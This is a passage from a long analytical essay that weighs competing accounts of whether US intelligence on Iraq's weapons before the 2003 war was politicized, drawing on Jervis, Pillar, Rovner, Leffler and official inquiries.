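INR's dissent was also milder than people often remember. The bureau thought that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to maintain and acquire the capability, but it considered the evidence inadequate for any stronger conclusion. Jervis doubts that INR had read the reports more carefully than the CIA. INR dismissed the story about African uranium because it thought Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was "bound to be caught", so it too was judging reports by what it already believed about the regime.

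No one, including INR, dissented on chemical and biological weapons. INR's silence is good evidence that even the most independent office in the government believed Iraq had these weapons, unless Armstrong is right that the officers maneuvered INR away from the main judgment. In that case, it is weaker evidence of what INR's analysts thought.

### The timing of the judgments

Jervis dates Bush's move toward war to the winter of 2001–2. If pressure produced the Estimate, the judgments should have become more certain after that date without much new information to justify the change.

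The Estimate differed from Clinton-era estimates mainly in claiming that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, was adding to its chemical stockpile and had mobile germ laboratories. Jervis argues that each change followed new reports. Curveball's stories began arriving in 2000, while Clinton was still president, and the CIA's mistaken analysis of the tubes began in spring 2001. He also points out that the Clinton-era and Bush-era estimates were closer to each other than to the truth.

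The argument from timing works well for the germ laboratories and the tubes, but less well for chemical weapons. Satellites began photographing the suspicious trucks only in March 2002, when, by Jervis's own dating, Bush was already moving toward war. The argument also has trouble with the CIA's public paper, which Prados found became more alarming between July and October 2002 in ways that matched the Pentagon's comments. The timing therefore suggests that the underlying belief was honest, but it does not show that officials worded that belief honestly in the months before the vote in Congress.

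In his review, Powers made a different argument, based on timing. He wrote that nothing new had emerged about Iraq's weapons in 2002, and that the attacks of September 11 and "loud talk from the White House" had made the subject urgent. He was wrong about the first point, because the trucks at an ammunition depot were new. But they would hardly have caused a national emergency if the White House had not already been interested in Iraq.

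### Al-Qaeda and Miscik's threat to resign

A comparison with the intelligence on al-Qaeda also helped to change Jervis's mind. The agencies faced the most pressure on this subject. Officials repeatedly asked the same questions, and the Defense Department set up its own unit to look for links between Saddam and the group. If pressure could change the agencies' judgments, it should have changed these. Yet the agencies kept saying they had no credible evidence that Saddam had a role in the September 11 attacks or was collaborating with al-Qaeda. They also warned, without being asked, that the aftermath of an invasion would be difficult and that it might increase support for terrorists. Jervis asks why a CIA that resisted pressure on these subjects would have yielded to it on weapons.

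Cheney and others went beyond the intelligence when they said in public that there was solid evidence of a connection. Jervis infers that the agencies were not supplying what these politicians wanted, because the politicians would then have had no need to exaggerate. He therefore calls such distortion a substitute for politicization.

Powers thought the same episode proved the opposite. Jami Miscik, the head of the CIA's analytic directorate, had threatened to resign unless the White House stopped pressing for a link between Iraq and the September 11 attacks. Two months before the invasion, according to Powers, the White House aide Stephen Hadley was still trying to make her change the wording of a paper on the subject. Powers complained that Jervis demanded "a strangely high standard for proof" of White House meddling.

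Jervis answered that Miscik's complaint concerned terrorism, while his chapter was about weapons. He argued that the administration had no need to press the agencies on weapons because it found their views generally acceptable.

Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, called this reasoning a blunder in a 2012 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*. He wrote that officials are more likely to threaten resignation over a fight they think they can win. Miscik might have resisted on al-Qaeda but let the weapons judgments stand because she saw no chance of stopping them.

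Nexon's objection is logically sound, and Jervis's reply makes it harder to answer. If nobody pressed the CIA on weapons, its record on al-Qaeda shows only how analysts behaved when they disagreed with the White House, and on weapons they mostly agreed with it. But Nexon's alternative requires that some people at the CIA privately doubted that Iraq had weapons and decided that arguing was hopeless. Some people did have doubts and give up in the case of Curveball, but there is very little evidence that anyone did so on the general question of whether Iraq had chemical or biological weapons.

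Miscik clashed with Cheney's office again in November 2004, when it asked her to declassify one section of a CIA report that would have helped justify the war. She refused, and when the agency's new director objected, she wrote him a memo. As she recalled for CNN Money's *Miscik's secret CIA memo* (2007), she told him that "telling only half the story" had got them into trouble "time and again". She was objecting to cherry-picking, which a government can do even when the intelligence itself is honest.

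Jervis interprets a famous British memo the same way. In July 2002 Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, reported on a visit to Washington. According to the memo, dated 23 July, he said that "the intelligence and the facts were being fixed around the policy". Jervis thinks this referred to al-Qaeda, because British and American intelligence agreed almost completely about the weapons, and Dearlove would hardly have complained that Washington was forcing analysts into a view he shared. That interpretation is plausible but not certain, because the sentence just before the quoted one mentions terrorism and WMD together. Tenet says Dearlove later told him that the memo's quotation was inaccurate.

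### The size and direction of the error

Powers thought none of these comparisons was really necessary. He wrote that the agencies were "wrong in every particular" and that every error helped the case for war, and that these facts "tell us what we need to know". He also proposed a general rule that the CIA does what the White House wants on matters the president takes seriously. Al-Qaeda is an awkward case for this rule, and so is the claim about African uranium. Powers himself acknowledged that Tenet had blocked that claim so often that Bush ended up citing the British for it.

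Jervis, much like the official inquiries, argues that the agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons because of what everyone already believed about Saddam. The agencies had also badly underestimated his programs before 1991 and were determined not to repeat the mistake. Someone who thinks a report is plausible will accept weaker evidence for it, and each accepted report makes the next one look more plausible. For example, Curveball's stories about germ factories seem to have made chemical weapons analysts more confident too.

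Jervis thinks the size of the error was partly bad luck. The judgments on biological weapons depended heavily on Curveball, and the judgments on the nuclear program depended heavily on a single CIA analyst who decided almost at once that the tubes were for centrifuges. Without these two men, he argues, the Estimate would have been much less alarming. Powers doesn't offer a comparable explanation of how the pressure produced the particular mistakes.

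Some evidence about what people believed doesn't depend on their word. The military took measures to protect its soldiers against chemical and biological attack, but a commander would sensibly do that even if he thought the chance of being gassed was only one in ten. Jervis puts more weight on the reaction after the invasion, when people throughout the agencies were surprised, even disbelieving, that the searches found nothing, and were slow to accept it. People who had knowingly written a false estimate would have expected the searches to fail.

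Jervis notes one piece of evidence on the other side: the United States assigned too few troops to guard the sites where it expected to find weapons, which is odd if it feared that terrorists would get them. He attributes this to the small size of the force and the generally incompetent planning for the period after the war.

Even so, he does not think the Estimate was sound. In his view, the most reasonable judgment in 2002 was that Iraq probably had active programs and a small stockpile of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. The evidence was good enough to win a civil suit against Saddam, where a claim need only be more likely than not, but not to convict him in a criminal trial. A politician given that judgment could honestly have said that he believed Iraq had weapons, but not that there was no doubt about it.

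### Politicization "late in the day"

Jervis makes one large concession, that as far as he could tell, the American and British agencies reassessed nothing in response to the UN inspectors' findings. The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and, by Powers's count, carried out about 700 inspections at some 500 sites before they left. Intelligence agencies had supplied around three dozen of the sites. The inspectors found no weapons, and they saw Iraqis using the aluminum tubes as parts of artillery rockets. Analysts still trying to get the answer right should have reexamined their assumptions.

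The agencies may not be solely to blame. It is unclear how much detail the inspectors gave the CIA about the tubes, or how much American intelligence the inspectors received. Jervis says the White House decided what to share with them. But he suspects that once analysts saw that Bush and Blair were committed to war, they knew a reassessment would be unwelcome and stopped looking closely at the evidence. He calls this "politicization late in the day". His best example is the CIA official who wrote, in an e-mail about Curveball before Powell's speech, that the war was going to happen regardless.

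Jervis allows that the political atmosphere had also done some damage earlier, by discouraging critical analysis and encouraging excessive certainty. A senior military intelligence official told the journalist Thomas Ricks that when Cheney declared himself sure, analysts thought, "who are we to argue?" A man that senior might have seen secret reports that they had not. Cheney could therefore have made analysts more certain by sounding certain himself, without threatening anybody.

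Powers replied that late in the day "is when politicization counts". This is a fair point about Powell's February speech and the decision to invade, but it is wrong about the Estimate, which the agencies finished before the inspectors went back. Powers argued in his review that by the time Powell spoke, the CIA plainly did not know where any weapons were, and that after this "no claim of imminent danger could be described as intellectually honest".

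That goes a little too far, since someone convinced that Saddam was an expert at hiding weapons could have gone on believing in the danger. Bush's claim on 17 March that the intelligence "leaves no doubt" is harder to excuse. Inspectors had been searching for almost four months by then, and he could learn what they had found without relying on the CIA.

### Feith's memoir and the reasons for war

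Jervis judged the politicians in "War, Intelligence, and Honesty" (2008), a *Political Science Quarterly* essay about the memoirs of Tenet and Douglas Feith, a former under secretary of defense for policy. In long extracts published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Jervis agrees with Feith that the administration did not lie about its mistaken belief that Iraq had active weapons programs. He allows that it may also have believed Iraq had ties to al-Qaeda.

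Jervis's accusation concerns the reasons given for war. Feith argues in his memoir, *War and Decision*, that Saddam's tyranny and past behavior made his regime an intolerable menace even if it had no active weapons programs and no link to al-Qaeda. On this account, inspections could not have removed the threat, because even if Saddam had cooperated fully, shown that he had no active programs and dismantled some dubious equipment, he could have started again later. War was avoidable only if Saddam went into exile or fell in a coup, and Feith opposed even these outcomes when the CIA proposed them, because they might have left Saddam's party in power.

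In public, however, the administration insisted that its target was the weapons, not the regime. Jervis writes that if Feith describes its thinking correctly, the diplomacy and the demand for inspections were "a charade", and the administration "lied to the American people about why they needed to go to war". Jervis thinks this would be much worse than the ordinary exaggeration that Dean Acheson, secretary of state at the start of the Cold War, defended as making things "clearer than truth".

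This verdict depends on whether its "if" is true. Feith was a senior official, and he wrote that Bush "had already committed his Administration to changing the regime in Iraq". The source notes for the same page of his book cite a report he sent to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld on 4 September 2002. If the commitment dates from around then, Bush had made it before he went to the UN on 12 September. But Feith was defending a war whose main public justification had collapsed, so he had an interest in saying that the weapons had never been essential. He also criticized the administration for resting so much of its case on them, which suggests that not everyone shared his view of the war.

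Other people give his account some support. Feith's notes to the *War and Decision* chapter *United Nations Bound* quote a May 2003 interview in which Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, named three fundamental concerns: weapons, support for terrorism, and the regime's criminal treatment of Iraqis. Bush said in 2004 that he would have gone to war even if he had known the truth about the weapons. Jervis thinks this is essentially right, although he warns that people are poor judges of what they would have done, and that any other answer would have made Bush look credulous. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) called it crucial that Bush and Blair both believed Saddam would not and could not change.

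None of this quite proves a lie. A person can have several reasons for doing something, believe all of them, and be willing to act on any one. Jervis says leaders tend to convince themselves that every consideration favors the policy they have chosen. Cheney, for example, once recognized that removing Saddam could throw Iraq into chaos, but he stopped believing it as he became more eager for war. If Bush sincerely feared the weapons and also wanted the regime gone, talking mostly about the weapons was spin, or at worst concealment.

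Bush lied, by Mearsheimer's definition, if he told people that Saddam could avoid a war by disarming after Bush had already decided that disarming would not be enough. Proving this would require records of what Bush told his advisers in the autumn of 2002, and a memoir by an under secretary is a poor substitute. The answer matters because, as Jervis notes, Powell and many Democrats in Congress supported the war only because they believed Iraq had the weapons and was building more.

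## Pillar and the charge of politicization

Paul Pillar agreed with Jervis that the weapons were not the real reason for the war. Unlike Jervis, he thought the administration's wishes had affected the intelligence agencies' analysis without anyone having to give an order. Pillar had spent most of his career at the CIA, and from 2000 to 2005 he was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, the government's senior intelligence analyst for the Middle East. He shared responsibility for the October 2002 Estimate. He thought the war was a mistake and says he always had.

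In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), a *Foreign Affairs* article published after he retired, Pillar accused the administration of ignoring its intelligence agencies, politicizing their work and misusing it in public. He conceded that the agencies had made real mistakes about the weapons, and he praised the WMD Commission for documenting them. He also agreed with the administration that the Clinton administration, Democrats in Congress and most Western governments had believed Iraq had the weapons. But he wrote that the intelligence "was not what led to the war" (quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth*, 2006).

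### Whether the intelligence mattered

Pillar's best evidence is what officials asked for. In *Paul Pillar*, an interview with the television program Frontline, he said that no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until about a year into the war. Military planners were sending the agencies many requests, but the president, the vice president and the national security adviser sent him none. Senators asked for the Estimate months after the White House had asked for a paper it could publish, which suggests that the White House had already made up its mind.

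Pillar also thought that the agencies' work as a whole was an argument against invading. They judged that Iraq was several years from having a nuclear weapon and that Saddam was unlikely to use chemical or biological weapons against the United States unless his regime was in mortal danger. Without being asked, they also warned of problems after an invasion, including a significant chance of violence between Iraq's communities. He remembers one senior official responding that this was too pessimistic.

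Pillar's account of the administration's motives is weaker. He argues that many governments believed Iraq had the weapons but preferred inspections and sanctions, so Bush must have had another motive, mainly the hope of shaking up Middle Eastern politics. But governments that share a belief can differ in how much risk they will accept, and the United States had just suffered the attacks of September 11. *Politicizing intelligence*, a commentary in the Christian Science Monitor, called this part of his case "weak". In March 2006, at a Council on Foreign Relations talk also titled *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, an editor from *Commentary* asked Pillar how he could know the real motives. He answered that he didn't know them, just as he didn't know those of Iran's leaders.

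Pillar developed the argument in a 2011 book, *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy*. *In Defense of Irrelevance*, Roger George's review of the book for the CIA's journal, says Pillar proves convincingly that the Estimate came too late to affect the White House's decisions in the summer of 2002 to plan the war. That seems right, but the agencies had been telling presidents for years that Iraq was probably hiding weapons, and the Estimate's timing does not rule out that those earlier reports influenced Bush.

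### Pressure without orders

The Senate Intelligence Committee and the WMD Commission found no pressure on analysts. Pillar told the Council on Foreign Relations that both inquiries had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and that they had unsurprisingly said no. In his experience, politicization almost never takes that form.

Politicization often begins with questions. Officials asked analysts to look again for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, even if they had found nothing the week before. Each request was reasonable by itself, and the person making it may have sincerely thought the analysts had missed something. But Pillar could not think of a case in which policymakers had pressed analysts equally hard in both directions. He compared their questions to a one-tailed test in statistics, which looks for an effect in only one direction. Suppose two groups have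 no real connection, but one search through a mass of ambiguous reports has a 10 percent chance of turning up something that looks like one. Ten independent searches would have about a 65 percent chance. Repeated requests could therefore produce apparent evidence of a link even if the analysts and the official were all honest.

Answering these questions also takes analysts' time. An agency that spends months looking for ties between Saddam and al-Qaeda has less time to study where al-Qaeda gets its support. Pillar considers this politicization even if every analyst keeps his integrity, because a policy rather than a threat has determined what they study.

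Politicization can also occur in the review that a draft must pass before it leaves the agency. The WMD Commission noticed that managers favored papers that fit the prevailing view, but Pillar complained that it never asked why. He thought managers obviously wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of giving a policymaker an unwelcome paper. A manager can avoid this without suppressing the paper, by asking for another source or sending the draft back for more work, and he can do so without believing the draft is right.

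Analysts could also avoid trouble by choosing their words carefully. They knew well before March 2003 that war was coming, and attention from policymakers is one way they measure success. Pillar described "a strong wind consistently blowing in one direction", and thought the desire to bend with it was natural "even if unconscious". Dozens of analysts writing about tubes, drones and germs might each drop a qualification or choose a slightly stronger verb. Pillar told Frontline that they might also have had a more honorable reason. If American troops were going to invade, no analyst wanted them to be surprised by nerve gas, so it was safer to err on the side of warning.

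Officials outside the intelligence agencies chose raw reports to use in public, meaning material from a source or an intercept that analysts had not yet weighed against other evidence. The case that Iraq was allied with al-Qaeda consisted largely of lists of such reports, such as a meeting, a phone call, or two people traveling to the same place. Every item on a list might be true, but Pillar remarked that with enough digging somebody could link him to his interviewer. He thought Powell's speech to the Security Council, read carefully, never quite asserted an alliance, though it was meant to leave that impression. That reading is generous, since Powell spoke of a "sinister nexus". Even if it is correct, arranging true facts in this way is a lie by Mearsheimer's definition only if the speaker knows that the conclusion is false, and Pillar thought one or two senior officials, apparently including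 Wolfowitz, had believed for a time that Iraq was connected to the September 11 attacks.

Pillar attributed less influence to these mechanisms than some of his admirers did. Asked what the agencies would have written without them, he said he suspected the judgments on weapons would not have been fundamentally different, though the wording, caveats and emphasis would have been. He treated the link to al-Qaeda differently, calling it "a manufactured issue". He also said he had no reason to think Tenet was willfully misleading anyone.

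If Pillar is right, Bush and Cheney may have been more sincere about the weapons, not less. A leader makes his views known, his agencies repeat them in firmer language, and he takes this as independent confirmation. He would be partly to blame for the error without having lied.

### Cheney's questions

Cheney's dealings with the CIA are the best-known example of one-sided questioning. Prados says Cheney visited its headquarters almost a dozen times, while the Senate Intelligence Committee counted five to eight visits. Cheney also sent his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, to follow up. When briefers checked with headquarters and returned with the same answer, Cheney sometimes sent them back for more. He pressed them when another agency's reports were more alarming than the CIA's, and was especially sharp about the CIA's refusal to accept the claim that one of the September 11 hijackers had met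 an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. Prados gives no example of Cheney objecting that a report was too alarming.

On 13 February 2002, for example, Cheney asked his briefer about a report that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. The CIA's WINPAC center replied that the claim came from a single foreign source and lacked crucial detail. The CIA then sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. He returned in early March, just after Cheney had asked again, convinced that the report was unfounded. The CIA circulated Wilson's findings through routine channels, with a comment that the officials he met "may have intended to influence as well as inform", but never gave them to Cheney.

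Prados concludes that the agency was reluctant to confront the vice president with a refutation. Tenet instead says that Wilson's report "produced no solid answers" and so was not urgent. The two explanations are hard to choose between. Officials in Niger would presumably have denied a secret sale whether or not it had happened, so an analyst could reasonably have given their denial little weight. Either way, Cheney may not have learned what Wilson found.

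Analysts could also see what happened to people who objected. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, had tried to remove an analyst over a speech about Cuba, and Pillar calls this one of the rare blatant attempts at politicization. It had nothing to do with Iraq, but Prados notes that Bolton's campaign came to a head in the summer of 2002 and that the offices he was attacking were also central to the work on Iraq.

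### The Pentagon's own analysis

In January 2002 Wolfowitz asked Feith's policy office at the Pentagon to look into links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, although this was a job for intelligence analysts and the Pentagon had its own. The Defense Department's acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, later reconstructed what the office did from documents and interviews with 72 people. He described his findings to the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2007, at a hearing published as *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008).

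On 25 July 2002 an analyst on loan to the office from the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a paper, "Iraq and al Qaeda: Making the Case". A senior analyst at her home agency disagreed with more than half of its 26 points. Her colleagues in the office had meanwhile turned the paper into a briefing for Rumsfeld, who told them to show it to Tenet. Tenet saw the briefing on 15 August and called it useful. He later told the inspector general that he had disagreed with it and was only trying to end the meeting nicely.

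Five days later the policy staff met the agencies' analysts and heard their objections. In September the staff gave the briefing to Hadley and Libby at the White House without making the changes discussed with the analysts and without telling Tenet. The slides described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda and listed the supposed Prague meeting, which the agencies thought nobody could verify, as a "known contact". On another slide, the staff claimed there were "fundamental problems" with how the agencies were assessing the evidence.

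Gimble found that this was legal and that Rumsfeld or Wolfowitz had authorized it, but he called it "inappropriate" because the staff had produced intelligence assessments without clearly telling senior officials that the agencies disagreed. He thought the available intelligence only partly supported the staff's analysis. Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, considered this devastating.

Feith argued that his office had only criticized the CIA's intelligence assessments and had made none of its own. Senator Carl Levin's office, in *Levin Releases Newly Declassified Pentagon Inspector General Report on Intelligence Assessment Activities* (2007), pointed out that the title of the slides began "Assessing the Relationship". Chambliss made a better point at the hearing, that the Prague report came from the Czech intelligence service, which did not disown its source until January 2006. The policy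 staff therefore had some reason to take the report seriously, but not to call the meeting known. In *IG Report* (2007), a news story distributed by DVIDS, the military's media service, a Pentagon spokesman repeated the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that probing questions had improved the agencies' work. This defended the staff's questioning but did not address Gimble's objection, which was to how they presented their own conclusions.

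The slides suggest that the staff exaggerated claims they believed. The slides were secret, and the staff had shown a version to Tenet, whose analysts could check it. That would have been a risky thing to do if they knew the claims were false. On the other hand, the title "Making the Case" suggests advocacy more than neutral inquiry, and Pillar thought of Feith's unit as an extension of a speechwriting staff. Feith also sent Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz a critique of a CIA paper on the subject, advising that the agency's interpretation "ought to be ignored". The two men may have followed this advice sincerely, but they could not have thought that the CIA agreed with them.

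### The draft of the public paper

Politicization of the CIA's own work is easiest to see in its unclassified paper of October 2002. Prados compared the paper with a July draft, which already had the same illustrations and much of the same argument. The later changes resemble Pentagon comments in a memorandum in which Feith's office listed the kinds of information it wanted from the agencies to strengthen the case for war. Prados thinks the memorandum's date suggests that it was a response to the draft.

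Prados saw no sign that anyone had done new analysis to support the stronger charges. This makes the paper hard to explain as honest error alone, even if some of the rewording was meant to match it to the Estimate.

Pillar worked on the paper and regrets it. He told Frontline that he and the others who wrote it had no substantive problems with it at the time. He later found its purpose improper because it was meant to strengthen the public case for war. This admission is fairly believable because it does him no credit. It also illustrates his theory well, since he had helped to make propaganda that he thought was accurate.

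### Rovner's explanation

Pillar describes how politicization happens but says less about why leaders interfere with intelligence when they could ignore what they dislike and avoid the risk of a scandal. The political scientist Joshua Rovner tried to answer this question in his MIT doctoral dissertation, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008). His book *Fixing the Facts* followed in 2011.

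Rovner argues that leaders press intelligence agencies when they have committed themselves to a controversial policy and need to win public support at home. The public assumes the agencies have secret information, so their endorsement is more persuasive than a politician's word. The leader can therefore no longer ignore an agency that hedges or disagrees. Rovner calls this the oversell model. He tested it on paired cases, including the Johnson administration, which first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it, and the American and British governments before the Iraq war. He found that domestic politics predicted politicization better than the organization of the agencies or the personalities involved did.

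Rovner distinguishes direct politicization, in which leaders use threats or rewards to change a particular conclusion, from indirect politicization, in which they tacitly signal what they want. He thinks the repeated questions about Iraq were such signals. He summarizes his argument in *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011). Until mid-2002, he writes, analysts suspected Iraq of keeping a small quantity of weapons and were candid about how little they knew, and policymakers tolerated their disagreements. Then the administration began building its public case, and the estimates became more ominous and less qualified. On 1 August the CIA gave senior officials a paper that confidently tied the aluminum tubes to a nuclear program, which seems to have been a minority view among the agencies. The October Estimate was the first to state definitively that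 Iraq possessed biological weapons.

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from Britain. While Blair's staff were preparing their dossier on Iraq, a press officer named Daniel Pruce suggested issuing it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that approves British assessments, because that "makes it more interesting to the media". He wanted to advertise that the dossier's unsupported assertions came from intelligence. Rovner attributes almost exactly this motive to leaders.

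The theory also helps explain why the agencies did not reconsider their judgments after the inspectors returned to Iraq. Once they had published those judgments, any revision would have been a public admission of error. Those who wanted to pursue doubts also got little help. Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's division chief for Europe, was trying to follow up reports from Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, whom French intelligence had recruited. Sabri denied that Iraq had mobile germ factories. When one of Drumheller's officers asked for a meeting about this, someone at headquarters refused, telling him "it's not about intelligence anymore" but about regime change.

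Rovner probably overstates the role of pressure in the change in 2002, since some of the mistakes were older, as Jervis pointed out. The theory explains the documents' growing certainty better than it explains the underlying belief. It also applies equally to a leader who is lying and one who is convinced, since both need to persuade the public.

### Objections to Pillar

Pillar has an interest in arguing that the intelligence did not matter, because he was partly responsible for some of the worst of it. George, who had worked with him and respects him, notes that intelligence comes across in the book as "more a victim than a perpetrator of failure". Pillar replies that he had no role in the Estimate's technical judgments. He admits that he might have said more about other explanations for Saddam's behavior, but thinks there was no compelling evidence for them. He also concedes that the weapons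 judgments would have been much the same without politicization. This makes him more credible, because blaming the White House for those judgments would have suited him better.

George also asks why there was so little uproar if the abuse was as blatant as the book claims, and why senior managers were so passive when their predecessors had sometimes pushed back. Part of the answer is that Pillar thought only the public misuse was blatant. He told Frontline that nobody refused to work on the weapons judgments, because the evidence gave them no grounds for refusing. On al-Qaeda, where there were grounds, people did protest, and Miscik threatened to resign. Pillar explained his own silence before the war by telling the Council on Foreign Relations that his job had been to provide analysis to whoever was in office. In 2003, while still in government, he did make his point about Powell's speech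 in a new introduction to his book on terrorism, but few people noticed.

A harder problem is that self-censorship looks much like agreement. An analyst who believed Iraq had the weapons and one who was unconsciously pleasing the White House would write the same confident sentence, and both would deny having felt pressure. Managers who sincerely accepted the consensus would also have demanded more proof for a draft that contradicted it. Pillar concedes that it is "impossible to say" how the atmosphere affected any particular analyst. Without an independent check, his theory could fit almost anything the analysts told investigators.

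Comparing documents written for different readers is a partial check for politicization, since an analyst who simply agreed with the White House would have no reason to write differently for each. Rovner reports that internal papers continued to reflect the ambiguity of the evidence while the estimates sent to policymakers became less cautious, as Tenet later admitted. This is not conclusive, because busy readers get shorter papers with fewer qualifications even without political pressure. But together with the July draft, it is fair evidence that politics affected how confidently the agencies wrote, and much weaker evidence that politics affected what they believed.

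Other critics thought Pillar had mostly described a failing of the agencies. The Christian Science Monitor commentary asked why analysts with second thoughts lacked the backbone to speak up, and called his article a damning commentary on the intelligence community. Danielle Pletka of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, went further in *It's no secret*, an opinion piece for the *Los Angeles Times*. She argued that the CIA was itself a political body that had tried to prevent Saddam's overthrow. Her evidence included its warnings of civil war, which she called inaccurate, but Iraq fell into sectarian war that same year. If the CIA opposed invading Iraq, it is also hard to see why it would have produced an Estimate so useful to the people who wanted to invade.

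Pillar accepted some of the milder criticism. He said the intelligence community was "not blameless", and that its members would have written somewhat different judgments if they had all had perfect courage and insight. But he declined to name individuals, because he mainly blamed the structure and atmosphere they worked in. He wanted Congress to make the agencies more independent, on the model of the Federal Reserve. That might have protected a doubter like Drumheller's officer against pressure from the White House, but not against pressure from managers who were already sure Iraq had the weapons.

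## Leffler: leaders were afraid and believed what they said

Pillar admitted that he did not know Bush's real motives. The historian Melvyn Leffler, best known for a history of the Truman administration's Cold War policy, tried to find out by asking the people around the president. In *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), he argues that they feared another attack like September 11 and sincerely believed that Iraq had weapons it might give to terrorists. He complains that too many books about the war dwell on lying and manipulation, but he also calls the invasion a tragedy and holds Bush responsible for it.

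### Fear, power and hubris

*Confronting Saddam Hussein* (Ard 2023), a review for the CIA's journal, praises Leffler's account of the pressure on Bush after the September 11 attacks. The White House received a long daily list of possible plots, which Bush's CIA briefer, Michael Morell, called a "god-awful idea". The FBI director warned of 300 potential terrorists in the United States. Someone also mailed anthrax to politicians and news organizations that autumn, killing five people and infecting 17 others.

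Bush's advisers connected these fears to Iraq because Saddam had used chemical weapons and, they thought, was hiding more. American operatives had also found evidence in Afghan training camps that al-Qaeda wanted such weapons, and Iraqi newspapers were applauding the September 11 attacks. The advisers feared that Iraq might arm terrorists who were about to attack the United States, though few of them expected an imminent attack by Iraq itself. They also feared that UN sanctions would collapse, and that Saddam would then rebuild his arsenal and use it to deter the United States from acting in the region.

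Leffler thinks fear mattered most in causing the war, and an article in The New York Review of Books likewise judged that without it there probably would have been no invasion. But Leffler also blames confidence in American power and hubris. The quick defeat of the Taliban in Afghanistan gave Bush's team great confidence in that power, and on 21 November 2001 Bush took Rumsfeld aside to ask how the planning for Iraq stood. By hubris, Leffler means an exaggerated sense of American goodness and greatness, which led Bush to assume that Iraqis would welcome an occupation.

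Leffler found no senior official who doubted that Iraq had the weapons, which is the best evidence that the leaders were sincere. The historian Richard Immerman, one of the more skeptical reviewers of Leffler's book in *Roundtable Review 15-6* (Costigliola, Casler and colleagues, 2023), agreed that no adviser had doubted it. Ard, a former CIA officer, adds that no intelligence report or briefing contained such doubts either, and that the reports Bush's team usually saw were more alarming than the October 2002 Estimate. Even Powell and his deputy, Richard Armitage, believed Iraq had the weapons, and Armitage later became an outspoken critic of the war. If the leaders had invented the weapons, one would expect an insider who turned against the war to have said so by now.

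Leffler concludes that nobody bullied the analysts, but according to Ard he relies mostly on the WMD Commission for this. His agreement is therefore not independent support for the commission's finding.

Leffler also concedes that Bush and his advisers "often exaggerated" the intelligence on Iraq's nuclear programs and its links to al-Qaeda. The historian Brandon Wolfe-Hunnicutt pointed to this concession in a second debate about the book, introduced by McCoy (2024) in *Introduction, Roundtable on Melvyn P. Leffler, Confronting Saddam Hussein*. He could not see how this differed from lying or manipulation.

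Overstating the evidence is different from lying about whether Iraq was dangerous. An official who feared Iraq might overstate the evidence because he thought the public was not frightened enough. Leffler's evidence that the leaders were afraid therefore supports their honesty about the threat much more than their honesty about the strength of the intelligence.

### Interviews and memoirs as evidence

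Leffler had not relied on interviews in his earlier books, and he worried that former officials could spin their accounts too skillfully for him to get past. Eric Edelman, who had worked for Cheney, encouraged him to try and arranged several of the meetings. Between 2010 and 2021 Leffler spoke to more than twenty people, including Cheney, Powell, Wolfowitz, Feith, Libby, Hadley and Condoleezza Rice, who had been Bush's national security adviser. He did not interview Bush or Rumsfeld. Libby urged him to forget everything he had read, but Leffler checked what his interviewees told him against declassified American and British papers, UN records and captured Iraqi files.

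Immerman thought the result came uncomfortably close to "the history that policymakers want to be written". When he wrote about Wolfowitz, he chose not to interview him, because he would not have known what to believe or how to check it. The agreement between the interviews and the officials' memoirs did not reassure him, since the same people had produced both. In his reply to Costigliola and colleagues, Leffler wrote that his subjects would dislike his picture of them as too fearful, too proud and not prudent enough. That is probably true, but an official accused of lying a country into war might gladly accept being called too fearful instead.

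An official who had really been afraid and one who had lied would both tell a historian, ten years later, that they had been afraid. The historian Joseph Stieb (2023) makes this point in *Confronting the Iraq War* about the claim that Bush had kept an open mind about war, writing that for Bush's former advisers to say otherwise "would admit duplicity or fanaticism". Their testimony is stronger evidence where they had less reason to praise him. Leffler was surprised, for instance, that even some advisers who criticized Bush's policies described him favorably.

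Leffler wrote that there was "no reason to doubt the veracity" of the officials' claim that they had acted in self-defense. The political scientist Don Casler found this too trusting and wanted Leffler to publish transcripts. Leffler answered that his remark applied only to this claim, and that he had cited written documents confirming it. Costigliola counts seven. These documents are a much better defense than the officials' later accounts, because nobody writing a memo in 2001 or 2002 could have known that he would need an excuse for finding no weapons.

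However, the documents available to Leffler are not a fair sample. Wolfe-Hunnicutt pointed out that Leffler often used a website where Rumsfeld had posted papers chosen to support his memoir, while the Library of Congress holds about 345,000 items from Rumsfeld's files. Leffler replied that the main State and Defense department records are still classified, and that nobody had shown it would be better to ignore the public papers.

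Historians disagree about how to read a memo that Rumsfeld sent Bush on 30 September 2001. It proposed bringing down "another key State (or two)" that supported terrorism, besides Afghanistan. Rumsfeld wrote that the United States would fail in its aim if the war did not "significantly change the world's political map". Aaron O'Connell thinks this stretches the meaning of self-defense very far. Leffler replied that the memo begins and ends with the need to stop states from supporting terrorists, and does not mention spreading democracy. Both descriptions are accurate. The memo is good evidence that Rumsfeld was worried about terrorism and that his worry did not depend on Iraq having any particular weapon.

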